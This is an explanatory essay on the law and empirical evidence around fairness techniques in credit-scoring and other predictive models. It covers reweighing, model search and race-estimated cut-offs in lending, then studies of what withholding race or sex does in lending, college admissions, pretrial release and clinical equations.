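Suppose the lender trains its model with reweighing and sets a cut-off of 0.59. Middle-band easterners score 0.65 and get loans, while middle-band westerners score 0.57 and don't. Without the weights, but with the same cut-off, the whole middle band would score 0.60 and pass. By Bent's test, 120 westerners lost a loan because of the weights, and 40 of them belong to B. The lender would answer that without the weights it would have kept its old cut-off of 0.7 and refused them anyway. That is believable, since approving the entire middle band would cost it a third of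 its profit. The outcome of the case could depend on which comparison a judge finds natural.

Kim's categories don't settle it either. She considers oversampling safe and training-only methods uncertain, but cites the same paper by Kamiran and Calders as an example of both. The distinction would depend on whether the data was flawed. An employer whose records reflect biased supervisors could say that it was correcting the records. The lender's repayment records are accurate, so it would have to defend the weights as a way of narrowing the gap.

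**Searching among models.** The lender's two imperfect scorecards earn the same profit, and the lender picks the one that approves 190 people from B instead of 110. As a result, 80 fewer people from A get loans. But the developer built both scorecards without using race, and nobody was entitled to be judged by either. Searching is the easiest of the three methods to defend, above all for employers and mortgage lenders, who still face disparate impact claims. It would be odd for the law to punish them for looking for a less discriminatory alternative. Timing still matters. A lender that had already scored its applicants with one card and then switched would be in a position closer to New Haven's.

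Bent notes that a constraint on group rates works much like a fast search, in which the computer tries neutral models one after another until one meets the four-fifths ratio. He sees this as a possible defence of constraints, but adds that it invites comparison with quotas. The similarity could also count against searches, because a court that saw the constraint as a quota would have reason to scrutinize a search through thousands of models that stops at a chosen ratio.

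**Blind post-processing with estimated race** moves the lender's cut-off according to each applicant's estimated chance of belonging to B. This method is the most exposed to legal challenge. The district is an irrelevant proxy, so Harned and Wallach's exception applies. The adjustment is mechanical and aims at a numerical target, which Kim warns against. The lender also has a written estimate of race for every applicant, which would be difficult to reconcile with Regulation B's ban on considering race in any aspect of a credit transaction.

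Yet this policy approves the same 630 people as reweighing with a cut-off of 0.59. The lender could calculate the cut-offs once, delete the model that estimates group, and keep a short table of cut-offs by band and district. Because the decisions are identical, any legal distinction between the two methods must rest on how and why the lender built its rule.

A similar system has operated with the government's approval. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a Fair Housing Act case against Meta over how its software chose which users saw housing advertisements. Meta then built a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with the people eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race, and adjusts later deliveries to narrow the difference. The software that makes the adjustments receives group totals and no individual's race. A federal judge approved the settlement, but nobody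 contested the method, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would rule if an excluded user sued. In 2025 the same department published the memo on proxies.

### Proxies and positive action in Europe

European law puts more weight on whether a proxy amounts to direct discrimination, because direct discrimination has no general defence. In the classic British case, *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. That age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination because pension age depended entirely on sex, even though the council's rule never mentioned sex and was only meant to help pensioners.

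In a 2023 article, *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth build on this reasoning to argue that some biased models are directly discriminatory, including models that rely on a proxy inseparable from the protected characteristic. Most lawyers treat biased models as indirect discrimination, which a company can justify. If everyone in the east belonged to B and everyone in the west to A, a European lender could not defend a lower cut-off in the east by saying that its model is attribute-blind.

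When a proxy is right 80% of the time, the answer depends more on the lender's reasons. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked a car buyer for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU. The Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, and found neither direct nor indirect ethnic discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district and under two metres elsewhere, saying that residents of the district tampered with them. By contrast, the Court said this would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept the policy for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents. A lender that favours the east because most easterners belong to B has a reason of that type, and *James* suggests that a generous motive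 would not stop this from being direct discrimination.

European law allows positive action only within limits. The Court has rejected rules that automatically prefer one sex at the point of selection, but in *Badeck* (2000) it accepted rules from the German state of Hesse that reserved at least half of certain training places for women and guaranteed interviews to qualified women where they were under-represented. These measures improved women's chances of competing without deciding who got the job. Collecting more records on a group so that a model's predictions for its members are accurate fits that pattern fairly well. Adjusting a model until the groups' approval rates match is closer to deciding the result. The lender would still need a national law that permits either measure.

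## What withholding the attribute has cost in practice

Lawyers still disagree about whether lenders may use race or sex in training, but most lenders already may not use either at prediction time. Such a ban can lower a model's accuracy, change the gap between groups, and move loans or places from some people to others. These effects don't always occur together. None occurs in the running example, because group doesn't improve the prediction of repayment once the credit band is known.

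Researchers have looked for these effects in records from lenders, universities, courts and hospitals. Accuracy usually falls very little. The other two effects can be much larger, and they don't always hurt the group the ban protects.

### A lender's own books

The most direct evidence comes from *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), which examines 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The records include every input to the platform's risk model, which did not use race or sex. The paper compares profits across groups instead of approval rates. If a lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, loans to every group should earn about the same, and a group whose loans earn less is being undercharged for its risk.

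Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. Relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men paid too little, and women paid too much.

The platform kept its own risk score secret, so the researchers trained a model on the same variables. This model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. A second model that also used each person's estimated race and sex matched the actual default rates of every group.

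| | Without race and sex | With race and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than a repayer | 66.5% | 66.7% |
| Approval rate, Black applicants | baseline | 3 points lower |
| Approval rate, women | baseline | 1.5 points higher |
| Approval rate, men | baseline | 0.5 points lower |
| Average interest rate, Black borrowers | baseline | 0.8 points higher |

The difference in the first row is within the margin of error, so anyone who checked only overall accuracy would conclude that the ban does no harm. The remaining rows show that withholding sex worked against women, while withholding race worked in favour of Black applicants, who would get fewer loans at higher rates from the model that uses race. Coots and colleagues treat both as pricing errors, but a reader who cares more about the approval gap could reasonably see the effect of withholding race as a point in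 favour of the ban.

Two other explanations, lender caution and comparison shopping, did not account for the profit gaps. A cautious lender might accept lower returns from safer borrowers, but this one set some of its highest target returns for Black borrowers and men. To test whether these groups were better at shopping around, the researchers simulated every approved applicant taking the first offer, and the pattern stayed the same.

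The study is limited by the platform's having to estimate race and sex from names and addresses. A profit comparison also can't detect unfair refusals, since a lender that turned away Black applicants at random and priced the rest correctly would pass. The study covers only one platform, although Coots and colleagues cite other work that found similar errors in ordinary credit scores. They also suggest the mispricing could count as disparate impact under ECOA, which is harder to argue now that the CFPB has removed the effects test.

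### Why women lose

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, compared three kinds of law using public data from Home Credit, a lender that operates in several countries. In Singapore, lenders may collect data on applicants' sex and use it in their models. In the EU and Canada, they may collect it but not use it to decide on individual loans. In the United States, they may generally do neither.

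Withholding applicants' sex increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and cut profit by about 0.25%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an article about the study by one of its authors. The measure of discrimination compares how often approved women and approved men repay. If approved women repay more often, the lender is holding women to a higher standard. Because the 2.8 figure is a ratio, the gap could have been small at first and modest afterward.

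The article explains the result with an example about work experience, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a lender breaks even when applicants have a 70% chance of repaying, and 100 applicants have three years of experience. Twenty are women, 85% of whom would repay, and 80 are men, 60% of whom would. A lender that knows each applicant's sex approves the women. A lender that doesn't know gives all 100 applicants the same 65% chance of repaying and refuses them all.

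The blind estimate is 20 points too low for the women but only 5 points too high for the men. A model without the attribute gives everyone the average for people with the same features, and that average is closer to the larger group's repayment rate. Averaging lowers the estimates for women in these data because they repay more often than their other features suggest, whereas it raised the estimates for Black borrowers in the American data, who repaid less often than their features suggested.

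The size of the error depends on how well the features predict the group. If 96 of the 100 applicants had been women, the blind estimate for a woman would have been only one point too low. A lender with hundreds of variables may therefore lose little by dropping sex, because together the variables nearly identify it.

Kelley and colleagues found another cause of the added discrimination in machine learning models. Removing sex also changed which features the training procedure selected and constructed, and they attribute the increase to this change rather than to the missing variable itself. The machine learning models still discriminated less than logistic regression and were more profitable.

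For lenders that may collect sex but not use it in decisions, the study tested several training-only remedies. One rebalances the training data by dropping some men or repeating some women. If men and women counted equally in the example above, the model would score everyone with three years of experience at 72.5% and approve all 100. The women would get their loans, but so would 80 men who are poor risks, and the lender would lose 5 where an attribute-aware lender would earn 3. Kelley and colleagues also tried using sex only to choose the model's settings, which reduced discrimination and lowered profit slightly.

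Predicting each applicant's sex from the other variables worked better than rebalancing. The predictions were correct up to 91% of the time, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a firm could train the predictor in a country that allows it to collect sex and apply it in one that doesn't. In the United States, Regulation B would probably prevent this.

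Data from a Mexican online lender support the same conclusion. Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) found in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* that fitting separate models for men and women can allocate credit more fairly without a substantive effect on predictive performance. The US aid agency USAID (2024) summarized what seems to be the same research and reported more credit for women without higher default rates. In studies like these, nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

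### When removal changes little

Dropping the attribute can also change little. In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) built a simulation from 1990 Boston mortgage applications. They trained a model on 2,000 applicants with about 50 variables each and compared its predicted default rates for white, Black and Hispanic applicants in a new sample. When they removed race, much of the difference between the groups remained. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it.

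This is good evidence that banning a few proxies won't equalise prices. It doesn't tell us about accuracy, because the Boston data don't record who defaulted. Gillis and Spiess simulated the defaults and assumed that race had no effect on them beyond the other variables, so race could not improve the predictions.

They argue that in other conditions exclusion can widen the gap. Credit scores may treat loans from finance companies less favorably than bank loans, and minority borrowers use finance companies more. If a credit score understates how reliable those borrowers are, a model that uses race can learn to give the score less weight for them, while a model without race has to weight it equally for everybody.

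A more recent paper, *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), trained a default model on financial variables alone and found that several of them, including the customer's credit limit, still affected predictions differently for men and women. It treats this as gender leakage. But any feature that differs between men and women will produce such a pattern, as with Ferrara's test, so a lender can't tell from the finding whether women are worse off.

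*Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) favours leaving the attribute out. In its simulation, a model without sex and race made a profit of $70,000 and met the four-fifths ratio for women, while models with explicit fairness constraints lost between $365,000 and $450,000. The data are synthetic, and the losses are suspicious because a lender could satisfy demographic parity at no cost by lending to nobody. A constrained model's $450,000 loss therefore reflects a failure to maximise profit as well as the cost of fairness. No model made a profit while meeting the ratio for both sex and race.

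### University admissions

American universities have had to drop race from their admissions decisions since the *SFFA* ruling in 2023, which changes little at colleges that accept nearly every applicant. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) models admissions decisions from 2012 to 2020 and finds that the effect of race and testing policies on who gets in varies with a college's selectivity.

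*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) examined software that ranks applicants so that staff know whose files to read first. Removing race made the top-ranked pool less diverse, with no meaningful gain in academic merit. To test how much an individual's rank depends on luck, the study repeatedly retrained the ranking model on random resamples of the same data. Under any one policy, at most 9% of applicants always ranked in the top 20%. Removing race made the results even more arbitrary for most applicants, a harm to individuals that comparing groups would not detect. But the ranking was already so unstable that the larger problem may be the software.

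*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) shows in an empirical example from college admissions that withholding race can reduce both diversity and academic quality. According to Inside Higher Ed, the study used a national survey that followed students from 1988 to build procedures that would admit as many students as possible who would go on to earn high grades in college. Only one of the two procedures used each applicant's race.

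Withholding race can make a model worse at ranking people within a group. Suppose test scores predict college grades well for white students but less well for Black students, who have had less access to coaching, while school grades predict equally well for both. A model trained mostly on white students without using race will put a lot of weight on test scores. If a college wants to admit 100 Black students, that model's ranking will pass over some of the strongest. A model that uses race will rank them better, so the college can admit the same number of Black students with higher expected grades, or more Black students with the same expected grades.

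Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses the predictions, for instance through different cut-offs, but never the predictions themselves. Cruz and Hardt also adjust only the cut-offs in their later experiments. The double gain therefore requires the college to use race both to predict and to decide. If the college added race to the predictions but kept one cut-off, the change could help or hurt Black applicants.

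### Deciding whom to release before trial

Black defendants in New York City's courts were at a disadvantage because of their race. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) used 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had released a Black or white man before trial. They predicted who would miss a court date, the only concern New York law let judges consider when setting bail. Then they simulated releasing the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

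| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Leaves race out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Averages race out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Scores everyone as if white | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Black men made up 76% of the sample. Half the sample is about 132,000 cases, so leaving race out shifts roughly 7,800 releases from white defendants to Black defendants and adds about 40 missed court dates. Accuracy hardly changes and the gap in release rates narrows, but some white defendants near the cut-off are no longer released.

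Leaving race out has little effect on missed court dates because the defendants who swap places between release and detention are almost equally risky. Black defendants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to miss a court date than white defendants with the same charges and record, but the model predicted poorly with or without race, explaining less than 5% of the variation. Many defendants therefore had nearly the same predicted risk. Moving the estimate by a few points pushed thousands of them across the release cutoff, and those who swapped differed in actual risk by around half a percentage point on average. At a release rate of 90%, few defendants are near the cutoff, and leaving race out raised the Black share of those released by less than half a point.

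Yang and Dobbie think leaving race out doesn't go far enough, because other inputs then pick up part of its effect. A drunk-driving charge, which is more common among white defendants, lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points when the model included race and by 7.2 when it didn't. Their first remedy is Pope and Sydnor's averaging method. Their second fits the model on white defendants only and applies it to everyone. At a release rate of 90%, the second remedy is less accurate, with 12.9% missing a court date compared with 12.6% under the first, probably because it is fitted on only a quarter of the cases.

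They estimate that, at a release rate of 50%, averaging race out would have released 3,500 more Black defendants citywide than leaving it out. This estimate seems to be twice as high as it should be. It matches the 0.92-point difference in the Black share of released defendants multiplied by all 379,048 cases that had a bail hearing. Only half of those cases ended in release, so the difference should be about 1,750.

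The larger weakness is selection, because the data show who missed court only in the 70% or so of cases where a judge released the defendant. Judges presumably detained the people they thought riskiest, so a model fitted to released defendants may be wrong about the detained ones it would release. Also, a missed court date may result from a work shift or lack of transport, which a judge could address with a reminder or a bus ticket.

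### Medicine

Clinical formulas offer the largest natural experiments, because medical bodies have removed race from several of them and researchers can recompute millions of results.

Doctors compare a patient's breathing test with the result expected from a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. Older equations also expected lower values from Black patients, so the same result looked healthier in a Black patient than in a white one. In 2024 James Diao and colleagues compared equations with and without race in large American and British datasets. Both kinds predicted symptoms, later illness and death about equally well. Switching to the race-free version would change whether 12.5 million Americans count as having impaired breathing. One type of impairment would become 141% more common among Black people and 69% less common among white people. Annual disability payments would rise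 by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

A change with almost no effect on accuracy can redistribute a great deal of money. A lower breathing score helps a veteran claim compensation, but it can also lead to a firefighter losing a job or make a surgeon reluctant to operate.

For kidney function, researchers can check the estimates against direct measurements. Inker and colleagues compared the 2009 equation, which includes the race multiplier, with two ways of removing race:

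| Equation | Typical error, Black patients | Typical error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier nearly doubled the error for Black patients and reversed its direction. Refitting the equation spread the error across all patients, as pooling men and women did in the loan example. For Black patients, the 2021 equation is about as inaccurate as the 2009 one but errs towards diagnosing disease. It is less accurate for everyone else. The difference between the errors for Black patients and for everyone else grew from 3.2 to 7.5.

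Specialists accepted this because overestimating kidney function can delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list, while underestimating it may lead a doctor to restrict a useful drug. In a 2023 projection, Diao and colleagues found that the new equation would newly classify more than 400,000 Black adults as having chronic kidney disease and remove that label from more than five million non-Black adults. Some of those five million do have the disease. Equations that leave out race but add a second blood marker, cystatin C, were more accurate and had smaller differences in accuracy between the groups, so it was better to measure something more closely tied to kidney function than race is.

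An older obstetric calculator also used race and ethnicity, and it predicted a lower chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean for Black and Hispanic women. In 2021 William Grobman and colleagues replaced it with one that omits both and adds treatment for chronic high blood pressure. The new calculator predicts about as well.

Withholding race has looked most harmful in cancer prediction. Sara Khor and colleagues (2023) built models to predict whether colorectal cancer would return after surgery. The model without race or ethnicity missed 12% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3% among white patients, and adding race and ethnicity narrowed the difference. The study had 4,230 patients in total, so the numbers for each minority are small. Anna Zink and colleagues (2024) found a likely reason for this kind of error. A family history of colorectal cancer predicts the disease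 less well for Black patients, probably because their records are less complete, but a model without race treats "no family history" as equally strong evidence of low risk for everyone. Including race made the model fit the data better and placed more Black patients in the high-risk group that doctors would screen first.

### When both groups and the lender lose

In all these cases somebody gains from the ban, but that isn't guaranteed. In *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019), a profit-seeking bank that is not allowed to use the attribute can end up refusing everyone in both groups.

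This happens when a feature predicts opposite outcomes in the two groups. Suppose half of each group owns a home. In A, 90% of owners and 40% of renters repay, while in B, 40% of owners and 90% of renters do. A lender that knows each applicant's group approves A's owners and B's renters, 500 people in all, and earns 100. A blind lender sees that 65% of owners and 65% of renters repay, so it approves nobody and earns nothing. Complete reversals must be rare, and another feature that revealed group membership would let the blind lender make the same decisions as the first. The family history example is milder because the feature predicts less in one group but in the same direction.

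Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that rules on outcomes are safer in this respect. If a regulator requires both groups to benefit equally from lending and lets the bank use the attribute, the disadvantaged group never ends up worse off, and nobody in it who had a loan loses it. The guarantee holds only if the regulator correctly identifies which group is disadvantaged. In one of their examples, all borrowers value a loan equally, and the bank approves two-thirds of one group and one-third of the other. The regulator requires equal opportunity, meaning equal approval rates among people who would repay. The bank already approves every good borrower in the second group but only six in seven in the first, so it complies by refusing one in seven of the second group's good borrowers. That group's approval rate falls from 33% to 29%.
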